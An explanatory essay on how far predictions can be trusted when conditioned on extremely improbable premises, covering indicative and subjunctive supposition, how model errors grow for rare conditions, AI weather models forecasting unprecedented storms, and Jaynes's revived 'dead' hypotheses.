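# Can predictions be trusted when they start from an extremely improbable premise?

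## What it means to reason from an extremely improbable premise

A conditional prediction is a judgement about what is or would be true if some premise holds. Most premises that people reason from are fairly likely, such as rain tomorrow or a rise in interest rates, and people can check their predictions against plenty of past cases. Philosophers, probability theorists and game theorists have also studied the harder case, in which the agent making the prediction considers the premise almost impossible. AI researchers now study it too, because some designs for AI systems rely on such predictions.

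Someone could ask a forecaster or a language model whether, if Yellowstone has a massive eruption next year, geologists will turn out to have badly underestimated the molten rock beneath it. IBTimes UK puts the probability of such an eruption in a given year at one in 730,000. The US Geological Survey (USGS) describes the magma chamber as only 5 to 15 per cent molten and is not sure that it holds enough magma to feed an eruption at all. To answer the question, the forecaster therefore has to assume something that their own picture of the volcano almost rules out.

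That picture is part of the forecaster's world model, meaning whatever an agent uses to assign probabilities to states of the world, whether the agent learned it from data or built it from explicit hypotheses. Call the premise E and the proposition in question A. The conditional probability P(A|E) is the probability of A given E, and the textbook definition, the ratio rule, is a quotient:

P(A|E) = P(A and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is above zero.

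Let E be a massive eruption next year, and let A be the hypothesis that the surveys have missed a large body of melt. Suppose the forecaster gives E a probability of one in 730,000, A one in a thousand, and A and E together one in a million (both figures involving A are invented). The probability of A given E is one in a million divided by one in 730,000, or 0.73. This calculation discards every state of the world without an eruption and rescales the remaining 1.4 millionths of probability to one. A forecaster who thinks the surveys are almost certainly right should therefore still say that, if there were an eruption, the surveys had probably missed a large body of melt, because most of the few ways an eruption could happen involve melt that nobody had found.

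### Tiny, zero and impossible

A probability of one in 730,000 is small but positive, so the ratio rule applies. Other premises are possible even though their probability is exactly zero. For example, a dart that hits a board lands on some exact point. If we treat the board as a continuous surface on which every point is equally likely, each point had probability zero beforehand, because infinitely many equal positive probabilities would add up to more than one. Possible events with probability zero are called null events.

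Questions about events with probability zero can make sense. In *Conditional Probability in the Light of Qualitative Belief Change*, Makinson (2011) retells an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Someone picks a point at random from the earth's surface. Given that the point lies on the equator, what is the probability that it is in the western hemisphere? The natural answer seems to be one half, but the ratio rule cannot give it because it would have to divide by zero.

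A premise that is logically false, such as Yellowstone both erupting and not erupting next year, gives a prediction nothing to describe, because no state of the world fits it. Makinson mentions two conventions for the probability of A given a contradiction, either leaving it undefined or setting it to 1 for every A, and neither helps a forecaster. The improbable premises that raise a real problem are those like the eruption or the dart.

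### Supposing something and learning it

The 0.73 is often a fair guide to what the forecaster will believe on the day the eruption begins, but this kind of inference can fail. In a 1986 postscript to *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, the philosopher David Lewis considers the sentence "If Reagan works for the KGB, I'll never believe it." Lewis reasoned that a KGB able to install its man as president could surely control the news as well. So on the supposition that Reagan works for the KGB, it is highly probable that Lewis never comes to believe it. But if Lewis actually learned that Reagan worked for the KGB, he would believe it immediately, and the prediction would be false.

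The two differ because people seldom learn only E. They also learn something from how they found out, in this case that the cover-up had failed. Lewis adds that it may be hard to judge what else one would learn along with E, since there are so many ways of learning something. Supposing E means reasoning as if it were true, without having learned it in any way. Someone who is told E, by contrast, has only a report, which may be false, and this is a serious possibility when the reported event is one in a million.

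### "If it did" and "if it had"

Supposing also comes in two forms, indicative and subjunctive. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2021) illustrates them with a standard example adapted from the logician Ernest Adams. If we suppose that Oswald *did not* shoot President Kennedy, then someone else did, since Kennedy was certainly shot. If we suppose instead that Oswald *had not* shot him, most people would say that Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed. In the first case, which is indicative, the agent treats the premise as a newly learned fact and keeps the rest of the evidence. In the second, which is subjunctive, the agent asks how things would stand if the premise were true, whether or not anyone knew it, as though a local miracle or outside intervention had made it so.

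The contrast also arises for future events. Bradley (2021), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals*, imagines Jim, a shrewd investor who almost never loses money, and a market in ostrich-farming futures that looks to an outsider like a bubble. The outsider can reasonably believe both that if Jim *does* invest he will make a lot of money, and that if Jim *were to* invest he would lose money. In the indicative case, the outsider treats Jim's investing as evidence that the market is sound. In the subjunctive case, the outsider keeps the belief that the market is bad, sets aside the belief that Jim knows what he is doing, and concludes that he would lose money.

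Grammar is only a rough guide to which kind of supposition a speaker has in mind. *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning* (Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski, 2026) gives the example of someone who remarks that, had the flag been flying, the King would have been at home in his castle. The remark is subjunctive in form but seems to treat the flag as evidence. A question in ordinary English may therefore leave unclear which of two quite different calculations is needed to answer it.

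The usual rule for an indicative supposition is the ratio rule. For a subjunctive one, Lewis introduced imaging in 1976. A world model can be treated as probability spread over possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. To image on E, the agent moves the probability of each world where E is false to the most similar world where E is true. Worlds where E is already true keep the probability they had. *Imaging Uncertainty* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) repeats Lewis's smallest example, in which three worlds have probability 1/3 each, E is true in the first two, and the second is more similar to the third than the first is. The ratio rule gives the first two worlds 1/2 each, while imaging gives them 1/3 and 2/3 because all of the third world's probability moves to the second. Lewis regarded both as minimal changes, though in different senses. The ratio rule preserves the proportions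 among the worlds where E is true, and imaging moves no probability to a less similar world than it must.

The two rules give very different results for Yellowstone. If the surveys are right in a world where the volcano stays quiet, then on a natural reading they are also right in the closest world where it erupts, and a local miracle starts the eruption. Moving probability from any world to its closest eruption world therefore leaves the magma chamber unchanged, so the probability that the surveys missed melt stays at 0.001, compared with 0.73 under the ratio rule.

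Gebharter and colleagues work through a less extreme example of the same pattern. Alice, an office worker, supposes that the fire alarm goes off. She puts the chance of a fire at 0.5 per cent, the chance that the alarm detects a fire at 98 per cent, and the chance of a false alarm at 15 per cent. To model the subjunctive supposition, they remove the causal link from fire to alarm and then set the alarm to sounding.

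| Probability of | Before supposing | If E is the case | If E were the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed melt (E: Yellowstone erupts) | 0.001 | 0.73 | 0.001 |
| Fire (E: the alarm goes off) | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Evacuation (E: the alarm goes off) | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The two suppositions give the same prediction for the evacuation, which in this model depends only on the alarm, but different predictions for the fire, which can set off the alarm. If a fire also drove people out directly, the predictions for the evacuation would differ too. Similarly, if undetected melt would make an eruption larger, the two suppositions about Yellowstone give different forecasts of the ash.

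The gap is also far wider in the Yellowstone row than in the fire row, and the ratio rule explains why. Since P(A and E) cannot exceed P(A), supposing E in the indicative can multiply the probability of A by at most 1/P(E). Alice's alarm has a probability of about 0.154, so the largest possible factor is 6.5. A premise with a probability of one in 730,000 allows a factor of up to 730,000. Confusing the two suppositions often does little harm when the premise is ordinary, but when the premise is extremely improbable, the same mistake can turn "almost certainly not" into "probably".

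Imaging has its own weakness. When the premise is this improbable, nearly all the probability has to move, so the answer depends almost entirely on which worlds count as closest, and the probabilities do not determine that. A geologist might object that an eruption from a mostly solid chamber is a bigger miracle than a little more melt. If so, the closest eruption worlds contain the extra melt, and the answer changes.

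### Coherence and accuracy

An agent's conditional predictions can be incoherent or inaccurate. They are coherent if they agree with one another, and with the agent's other probabilities, under the laws of probability, and accurate if they agree with what is, or would be, the case. A forecaster might say that, if there is an eruption, the probability that melt was missed is 0.73 and the probability that it wasn't is 0.4. These predictions are incoherent because the two probabilities should sum to 1, so at least one must be wrong.

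Correcting the incoherence does not make the numbers accurate. A second forecaster might give missed melt and an eruption together a probability of one in a hundred million, where the first gave one in a million. Dividing by the same one in 730,000, the second forecaster gets 0.0073. Both forecasters are coherent, but their answers cannot both be close to the truth. The laws of probability constrain how an agent's numbers fit together, but for the most part they do not determine which numbers it should start from.

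The published chance of another great eruption at Yellowstone is one in 730,000 per year. The gaps between its past great eruptions average about 725,000 years, and treating that average as a yearly rate gives nearly the same figure. The arithmetic is sound, but it uses only two gaps, and USGS calls an average of two intervals meaningless. Elsewhere, USGS notes that forecasts of this kind rely on few observations and that there are few opportunities to test them.

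This difficulty applies to any extremely improbable premise. A forecaster who answered a thousand questions, each with its own premise of one in 730,000, should expect about 0.0014 of those premises to come true within the year, so waiting to see who was right is impractical. For subjunctive suppositions, even a long wait would not help, because nobody observes what would have happened. Forecasters can check coherence without waiting for any event, but evidence of accuracy has to come indirectly, for instance from the physics of ash clouds or from smaller eruptions elsewhere.

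### Who needs such predictions

Planners have to consider what would follow from an extremely improbable event, even if a forecaster might prefer to decline the question. USGS calls the probability of a large caldera-forming eruption at Yellowstone within the next few thousand years exceedingly low, but it also says that such an eruption would bury vast areas of the United States in thick ash and perhaps alter the global climate. Its scientists have also modeled by computer where the ash would fall. Anyone drawing up a contingency plan needs these predictions. The low probability of an eruption affects how much to spend on the plan, but not what the plan should contain.

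Nuclear safety analysts write conditional probabilities into their criteria for accidents that hardly ever happen. *Severe Accidents*, a chapter of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's evaluation of the AP1000 reactor design, counts an accident as severe if it substantially damages the core, whether or not serious consequences follow outside the plant. Those consequences are a separate, conditional question. *Resolution of the Direct Containment Heating Issue for All Westinghouse Plants* (Pilch, Allen and Klamerus, 1996) addresses one part of it, the danger that molten core material, sprayed out under pressure, heats the containment building until it fails. The report treats the issue as resolved if the conditional probability of containment failure, given the accident, is below 0.1. A plant cannot meet that criterion merely by making the accident rarer.

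Choosing among actions also requires conditional predictions, and the improbable premise can be something the agent itself would do. In *Conditional Probabilities*, Easwaran presents the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's formula, in which the value of an act is the sum, over the possible states of the world, of the probability of each state given the act multiplied by the value of the act in that state. Causal decision theorists replace the conditional probability with a subjunctive counterpart, and Eva and colleagues trace their whole dispute with Jeffrey's followers to the question of which kind of supposition an agent should use. Under either theory, the agent needs a prediction for every available act, including those it is almost certain to reject. For example, a pilot may be almost certain that she will not ditch in the river partly because of what she expects would happen if she did.

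## How a model's small errors grow when the condition is rare

The two Yellowstone forecasters answered 0.73 and 0.0073, yet their probabilities for an eruption and missed melt occurring together differed by less than one in a million, a gap too small for any ordinary test to reveal. Small errors in any world model are amplified in the same way when the condition is rare, and simple algebra shows how large the resulting errors can be.

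### The bound

Let P stand for the true probabilities and Q for the model's, and suppose both give E a positive probability. Let d be the largest difference between P and Q on any single event, which mathematicians call the total variation distance. Write q for the model's answer, Q(A|E). By the ratio rule, the error in that answer is

P(A|E) − q = [P(A and E) − q · P(E)] / P(E).

Since P(E) is the sum of P(A and E) and P(E without A), the part in square brackets equals

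(1 − q) · P(A and E) − q · P(E without A).

The same expression with Q in place of P comes to zero, because q is exactly the share of E that the model gives to A. Subtracting that zero changes nothing, and leaves

(1 − q) · [P(A and E) − Q(A and E)] − q · [P(E without A) − Q(E without A)].

Each bracket now holds the model's error on one event, so it lies between −d and d. The weights 1 − q and q add up to one, so the whole expression is no larger than d in either direction. Hence

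|P(A|E) − Q(A|E)| ≤ d / P(E).

*DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (2025), a paper on the theory of machine learning, uses a looser version with 2d in place of d. Its proof bounds the errors in P(A and E) and P(E) separately, but the weights above show that the two errors cannot both have their full effect.

Suppose d is 0.001, so the model's probability for any event is off by at most a tenth of a percentage point. If E has a probability of 0.01, the conditional error can reach 0.1. For example, the truth might divide E evenly, with 0.005 inside A and 0.005 outside, while the model has 0.004 inside and 0.006 outside. The true probability of A given E is then 0.5, and the model's is 0.4. If E has a probability of 0.001, the truth can put all of E inside A while the model puts all of it outside. The true probability of A given E is then 1 and the model's is 0, even though the model's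 probability for every event is still within 0.001 of the truth.

| Probability of E | Largest conditional error if d = 0.001 | d needed to keep the error within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 1 (no limit) | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 730,000 | 1 (no limit) | 0.00000014 |

### The weight of rare conditions in training

Developers rarely know d. They usually know only an average score, which for many models, including language models, is log loss. When an outcome x occurs, the model's loss is −ln Q(x), which is small if the model gave x a high probability. The average loss is lowest when Q equals the true distribution P. The amount by which the model's average loss exceeds that minimum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), the average under P of ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

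To predict an outcome, a model in effect predicts whether E occurs and then predicts the rest given that answer. The logarithm turns the product of those two probabilities into a sum, so the divergence splits as well:

D(P‖Q) = D(whether E occurs) + P(E) · D(given E) + P(not E) · D(given not E).

None of the three terms can be negative. Dropping the first and last gives the counterpart of the earlier bound:

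D(given E) ≤ D(P‖Q) / P(E).

The middle term also shows how little training corrects a mistake about what follows E. Suppose E has a probability of one in a million, A is certain to follow from it, and the model assigns A a probability of only one in a thousand. Whenever E happens, the model's loss is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), but its average loss rises by only seven millionths of a nat. With a hundred thousand training examples, E probably never appears, and then every prediction about what follows E yields exactly the same training loss. A model can therefore score almost perfectly whatever it predicts after E, unless it assigns zero probability to something that does happen there, which makes the average loss infinite.

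Changing the scoring rule does not remove the problem. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution, and Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved a result that covers all such rules. If a small share λ of another distribution F is mixed into the true distribution G, the mixture's expected score falls short of the best by at most λ/(1 − λ) times a fixed amount, so the gap vanishes as λ shrinks. But if F gives extreme values far more probability than G does, F accounts for most of the mixture's probability far enough into the tail, however small λ is. Suppose G is a town's true rainfall distribution and F includes far too many cloudbursts. A model that mixes in one part in a million of F will score almost as well as G, but its predictions conditional on a sufficiently extreme downpour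 will come almost entirely from F.

The same difficulty arises in AI safety. The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate how often a neural network would behave catastrophically, even if nobody can find an input that makes it do so. One of its methods builds a simplified model of the network's internal activity by minimising a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that, because this divergence is an average, the method may pick out features that describe typical behaviour and miss those that matter only in rare cases. For instance, a "lethality" feature might help greatly in predicting catastrophes but be almost useless on ordinary inputs. The center lists the choice of a better loss among its main open questions.

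### Bayesian learning has the same gap

A Bayesian learner seems better protected, because it never discards a hypothesis that might be true. It spreads its belief over many hypotheses, predicts with their weighted average (the mixture), and shifts weight towards those that predict well. Let P, the truth, be one of them, with starting weight w. The mixture Q then gives every sequence of observations at least w times the probability that P gives it. Taking logarithms,

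ln P(x₁…xₙ) − ln Q(x₁…xₙ) ≤ ln(1/w).

The left side is the mixture's total excess log loss over n predictions. If the truth starts with a weight of one in a million, this total cannot exceed 13.8 nats, however many predictions the learner makes. The average excess loss per prediction therefore shrinks towards zero as n grows.

The bound leaves open when those errors occur, however. Imagine two hypotheses that agree about everything, including the probability of E, except for what follows E. The true one predicts A and its rival predicts the opposite. The rival starts with a weight of 0.999 and the truth with 0.001. Until E happens, both predict equally well, so the weights stay where they are and the mixture has no excess loss at all. The learner meanwhile gives A a probability of 0.001 given E. The first occurrence of E costs 6.9 nats, which is the entire allowance of ln(1/0.001), and after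 that the learner gets E right. But anyone who had asked about E beforehand would have received a very bad answer from a learner that satisfied its guarantee throughout. (In practice rival hypotheses also disagree about how probable E is, so that supposing E shifts weight between them, which is the subject of the next section.)

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger-looking result about the merging of opinions, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states in the form used here. Suppose P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, which means that any event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. Then, with P-probability one, the largest difference between P's and Q's predictions about the entire future, given the observations so far, shrinks to zero. A mixture that gives the truth a positive weight w always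 meets this condition, because it gives each event at least w times its true probability. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is essentially necessary for merging.

The shrinking difference in the theorem is the d of the first bound, so d/P(E) eventually becomes small for a condition that keeps recurring with some fixed probability. But the theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. In the example of the two hypotheses, d stays large until E has occurred, which takes a million steps on average if E has a one-in-a-million chance at each step. If E can happen only once, and does not, the learner's history will never contain anything about what would have followed.

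Absolute continuity does not help either, because it concerns only events to which Q assigns probability zero. Q can still be wrong by a factor of a million about everything else, and if E has probability zero under P, absolute continuity does not restrict Q's predictions given E. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points to a further limit. On a Bayesian reading, the theorem means that a forecaster with beliefs P expects the other forecaster's predictions to converge with their own. They can be certain of this and still have no reason to expect agreement in a scenario that they are sure will not arise.

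### Taking the strong storms out of the training data

All of these results describe worst cases, because they allow Q to be any distribution, including one that is perfect outside E and badly wrong inside it. Few real models go wrong in that way. An engineer who predicts how a bridge would behave under a load it has never carried relies on the same laws of elasticity that hold under everyday traffic. If those laws still hold at the higher load, evidence from everyday traffic supports the prediction, and the error inside E may be no larger than the error outside. An AI model that has learned such mechanisms could likewise do far better than d/P(E) suggests.

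Researchers can test this in weather forecasting by removing a rare condition from the training data and comparing the resulting forecasts with real storms. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did so in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead, then feeds its output back in to forecast further. Its training data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather.

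The team prepared five versions of these data. The first was complete. The second left out every snapshot in which air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed almost all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, and a quarter of the data overall. The third version, a control, was the same size as the second but kept all the strong storms. The fourth lacked strong storms only in the Western Pacific, and the fifth only in the North Atlantic. The team trained five networks on each version, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

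The networks trained on the complete data and those trained on the control data forecast these storms fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak. The networks trained without strong cyclones failed. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of the 255 forecasts from each of the two successful groups predicted a pressure below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones had the hurricane weakening at first and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for five days. Because the control networks succeeded, the smaller quantity of data can be ruled out as the cause of the failure.

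Some of the forecasts started from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in the reduced training data, so the starting state was itself a premise that the data excluded. The networks predicted that the storm would weaken towards the range they had been trained on, and nothing in their output showed that this was wrong. The same networks matched the others on weaker cyclones, on the paths of strong ones and on average error over the globe, as one would expect from the arithmetic of training losses.

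### What carried over from elsewhere

Networks trained without strong storms from one ocean did much better there than networks trained without strong storms from any ocean. They forecast that every test storm in that ocean would intensify, and many of their forecasts were well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the networks trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones performed about as well as those trained on the complete data. The result could have been different, since the inputs implicitly reveal location and a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

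Examples of other storms helped the model when those storms worked in the same way, but low pressure alone was not enough. Even the version without strong tropical cyclones contained many deep midlatitude storms, with pressures below 988 hPa, and they did not help. Heat released by condensing water drives tropical cyclones, while midlatitude storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two.

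That gives the reply about mechanisms some support, but the networks had not learned the physics as textbooks describe it. In a real cyclone, above the lowest layer of air, the inward pull of the pressure gradient roughly balances the outward forces on the rotating wind. Sun and colleagues found that this balance did not hold within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even in forecasts from the networks with complete data, which predicted the storms' strength fairly well.

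In April 2024 a storm brought Dubai about 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 kilometres wide. The highest value for that box in the training data was 33 millimetres. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, October 2026), by some of the same researchers, reports that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. The training data included many similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with at least as much rain as Dubai's. To test whether GraphCast had relied on those storms rather than extrapolating from weaker ones, the researchers briefly retrained it on data in which they had capped the other storms' rainfall at 30 millimetres and left Dubai's own record unchanged. Its forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 millimetres, though it still predicted the right wind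 and pressure patterns and its global scores barely changed.

The researchers call learning from other places in this way translocation, and it changes what counts as a rare condition. The downpour was unprecedented for Dubai but not for the hemisphere, and the model was evidently able to apply what it had learned elsewhere to Dubai. The experiment does not prove that such models never extrapolate. GraphCast tends to smooth out small-scale detail, which weakens the heaviest rainfall it predicts, and the researchers accept that this could hide some ability to extrapolate.

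Other recent work is more favourable to AI models, at least for extremes that are not wholly new. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) disputes earlier findings that physics-based models forecast records better. Many of those earlier comparisons used AI models trained to minimise squared error, which output the average of the possible outcomes and so miss the extremes. The paper instead compares models that issue a range of forecasts, using land temperatures from 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of record-breaking temperatures were higher than every forecast in the leading European physics-based ensemble, against 9 to 17 per cent for Google's WeatherNext 2. But a "record" here is the highest value since 1979 for one grid cell, month and hour. The same temperature may be common a few hundred kilometres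 away, so translocation could account for much of this success.

Results for cyclones are more mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that WeatherNext 2 (which they call FGN) located storms better than the European ensemble in about 90 per cent of the 41 cases they scored from 2025. It also reproduced the tendency of stronger winds to accompany lower pressure. But it underestimated peak winds for much of the forecast period, even though its training data included strong cyclones. Part of this error may come from those data, since ERA5 itself understates the winds. The researchers also note that cyclones cover only about 0.5 per cent of the grid points in global climate simulations, so a global average can hide large errors near them.

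A model with a better average score does not reliably make better predictions under unfamiliar conditions. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) describes a test of an AI ocean model under the climate of 6,000 years ago. The model reproduced the large-scale patterns and seasonal changes but performed less well in the ocean's interior. Among versions from different stages of training, those with a lower mean squared error did not always simulate the ancient climate better. The test was also mild, because the ancient conditions did not push the inputs far outside the training range.

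Giving the rare condition more weight in training helps if the data contain examples of it. Google trained WeatherNext Cyclones on a dedicated cyclone database as well as on global weather data. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, the model predicts storm intensity better than specialised regional models do, even though its input is far coarser. If the data contain no examples of the condition, developers have to produce them some other way.

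The Ai2 Climate Emulator is an AI model that imitates a physics-based climate simulation. Earlier versions worked only in a narrow range of scenarios. Sea temperature and carbon dioxide had risen together in most of the training data, so the emulator could not learn their separate effects. It did poorly on a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide and on seas 4 degrees warmer than those observed. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) reports that a new version, whose training included simulations with randomly chosen carbon dioxide levels, reproduced the physics-based model accurately in both cases. Some designs for AI systems similarly make a rare condition occur on purpose. The emulator's developers could do this because they could run the physics-based model under any conditions they chose, but the emulator also inherits that model's errors.

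## How an improbable premise revives discarded explanations

A forecaster usually has one leading explanation of how things work and a long list of others that are almost certainly false. Supposing E changes the weights of all of them. For any two hypotheses H₁ and H₂, the ratio rule gives

P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = [P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)].

The overall probability of E has cancelled out, so the effect of E depends on how much more surprising it is under one hypothesis than under the other. A hypothesis that was much less probable than its rival can therefore become much more probable. This is how the probability that melt under Yellowstone was missed rose from 0.001 to 0.73.

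Suppose an ordinary-looking coin lands heads 100 times in a row. A fair coin does this with probability (1/2)¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, while a two-headed coin does it every time. If the forecaster first gave the two-headed coin a probability of one in a million, the odds in its favour are now 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻³¹, or more than 10²⁴ to one. The two explanations are already about equally likely after 20 heads, because 2²⁰ is just over a million, and the probability of another head is then about 0.75.

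Improbability alone does not revive a discarded explanation. Any particular jumbled sequence of 100 heads and tails also has a probability of 8 × 10⁻³¹ if the coin is fair, yet supposing that it occurred gives no reason to doubt the coin. Someone might have rigged the flips to produce that sequence, but they could as easily have chosen any of the other 10³⁰ or so. The small probability of rigging is therefore divided among all the sequences, which leaves almost none for this one.

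### Jaynes's dead hypotheses

In *Elementary Hypothesis Testing*, a draft chapter of his textbook, the physicist Edwin Jaynes describes a robot that reasons strictly by probability theory. The robot has a box of widgets from one of eleven machines. Ten of the machines produce one defective widget in six, and the eleventh produces one in three. If the robot tests 50 widgets and all of them are defective, it calculates odds of about 10¹⁴ to 1 that the box came from the eleventh machine. It should then predict that the next widget will probably be good, since even that machine makes two good widgets for every defective one.

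In *Multiple hypothesis testing*, Jaynes's remedy is to add a third hypothesis, with an initial probability of one in a million, that something has gone badly wrong and 99 per cent of the output is defective. At first this makes no difference. After seven bad widgets in a row, the probability that they came from the eleventh machine has risen from 0.09 to 0.91, and the probability of a breakdown is only 0.02. After eleven, the probability of a breakdown is 0.63, and that of the eleventh machine has fallen to 0.36. Jaynes calls such a hypothesis "dead", but it is "held in abeyance until needed, like a fire extinguisher", and very unexpected data can bring it back.

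A revived hypothesis must still fit the data. If the share of bad widgets in a long run stays below about 79 per cent, the breakdown never becomes probable, because a machine that makes 99 per cent bad widgets would hardly ever produce so many good ones. A robot that found half of a long run bad would therefore settle on the eleventh machine because its other hypotheses fit worse, even though the eleventh machine also fits poorly.

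Jaynes's best-known example, *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, concerns a published experiment in which Gloria Stewart, a reported telepath, guessed cards with a one-in-five chance of being right each time. Chance alone would give about 7,420 correct guesses in 37,100 trials, give or take 77, but her reported score was 9,410. A telepath with that success rate is about 10¹³⁶ times as likely to get this score as someone who is guessing. Jaynes put the probability of telepathy at one in ten billion before considering the score, but if guessing were the only alternative, the score would make telepathy nearly certain.

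Jaynes remained unconvinced because the report could have arisen in other ways, such as faulty records, a hidden mirror, selective reporting or outright fraud. He calls all of these "deception", whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose deception had a probability of one in a thousand (an invented figure) and was as likely as telepathy to produce the reported score. The score would then rule out chance, but deception would still be ten million times more probable than telepathy, as it was before the experiment. A more sensational score would have strengthened the case for deception too. According to Jaynes, later investigations of these experiments also pointed to deception.

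Someone who supposes that Stewart really made 9,410 correct guesses has ruled out faulty records, but not the mirror. Someone who has only read the report must consider both. Jaynes met the same suspicion when he and G. L. Bretthorst announced a method of signal analysis that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. Other researchers did not believe them at first, so the two gave away their computer programs to let doubters try the method on their own data. This made deception a much less plausible explanation.

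### When the theory stays fixed

Sometimes a forecaster has no rival explanations, or agrees to set them aside. Suppose a die is certainly fair, and n rolls average 4.5 instead of the expected 3.5. The forecaster then has to work out what the rolls were like.

Every sequence of 100 rolls of a fair die is equally probable, so the probability of a mixture of numbers is proportional to how many orders it can come in. Fifty threes and fifty sixes average 4.5 and can come in about 10²⁹ orders. A mixture of 5 ones, 8 twos, 12 threes, 17 fours, 23 fives and 35 sixes has the same average but is far more probable, because it can come in about 4 × 10⁶⁵ orders. As the number of rolls grows, nearly all the sequences that average 4.5 have almost the same proportions of each number.

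The general result is the conditional limit theorem, which Van Campenhout and Cover (1981), in *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability*, proved for a fair die and for a wide range of other distributions. As n grows, the distribution of a single roll, given that the average is a, approaches

p(k) = e^(λk) / (e^λ + e^(2λ) + … + e^(6λ)),

where λ is the number that makes the mean of this distribution equal a. For an average of 4.5, λ is about 0.371, so each face is about 1.45 times as probable as the one below it. From one to six, the probabilities are approximately 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.17, 0.24 and 0.35. Mathematicians call this distribution tilted. Of all distributions with a mean of 4.5, it has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the fair die. The theorem says, roughly, that when a rare event happens, it happens in the least unlikely way.

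The divergence determines how quickly a mixture becomes improbable as the number of rolls grows. *Large Deviations and Statistical Ensembles*, a set of university lecture notes, shows that the probability of n rolls producing frequencies close to a given distribution is about e^(−nD), where D is that distribution's divergence from the die's own probabilities. When n is large, even a slightly larger D makes a distribution far less probable. The notes apply the same result to a gas, with particles in place of rolls and their energy levels in place of faces.

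Van Campenhout and Cover's proof replaces the fair die with one loaded to the tilted probabilities. This multiplies the probability of every sequence with a given total by the same factor, so once the average is given, the rolls have exactly the same probabilities under either die. The loaded die's expected average is 4.5, so assuming that average barely changes the probabilities for any one roll. *Entropy, concentration, and learning* (2024) describes the rolls as behaving as if they were drawn independently from the tilted distribution, even though fixing their average makes them dependent.

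The theorem applies only when very large values are sufficiently rare, as they always are with a die. When they are more common, an extreme total may have a quite different cause. For example, if a few insurance claims are vastly larger than the rest, a disastrous year is probably caused by one gigantic claim, while the other claims look much as usual. A forecaster who is wrong about the shape of the tail will then be wrong about how the disaster came about, as well as how likely it was.

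### A fair die or a loaded one

A forecaster who is nearly sure that the die is fair has to consider both that it is loaded and that a fair die had an odd run. Suppose the chance that someone has loaded it to the tilted probabilities is one in a million. The divergence between the two dice is 0.178 nats per roll, so the loaded die is e^(0.178n) times as likely as the fair one to average exactly 4.5 over n rolls. That factor reaches a million when 0.178n is 13.8, at about 78 rolls. If the run is longer than that, the die is probably loaded, and if it is shorter, the die is probably fair.

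(The details of the premise alter this only a little. If the average is *at least* 4.5, the loaded die draws level at about 70 rolls. If the one-in-a-million probability covers all possible loadings equally, they draw level at about 90.)

Both explanations describe the past rolls in the same way, as the swap in the proof implies, but they differ about the next roll. Earlier rolls don't affect a fair die, so its chance of a six is still 1/6, while the loaded die's chance is 0.35. The table compares a forecaster who thinks one die in a million is loaded with one who thinks one in a billion is.

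| Rolls averaging 4.5 | Chance of a six next, if one die in a million is loaded | Chance of a six next, if one in a billion is loaded |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 78 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 120 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 150 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

After 100 rolls, one forecaster expects a six about twice as often as the other, though they would need to inspect millions of dice to find out which was right. They agree again after 150 rolls, because the evidence for loading is then strong enough to outweigh even the smaller prior.

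More rolls would not settle which kind of loading to expect. Another faulty die might show only threes and sixes, each half the time. Its average is also 4.5, and over 78 rolls it is about three times as likely as the tilted die to hit that average exactly. If the two faults were equally common, the die with only threes and sixes would be the more likely explanation, so the 78 rolls would probably contain no ones. If that fault were a hundred times rarer than the other, the rolls would almost certainly contain some. The forecaster's prediction about ones therefore depends on how common each fault is relative to the other, though they may never have seen either.

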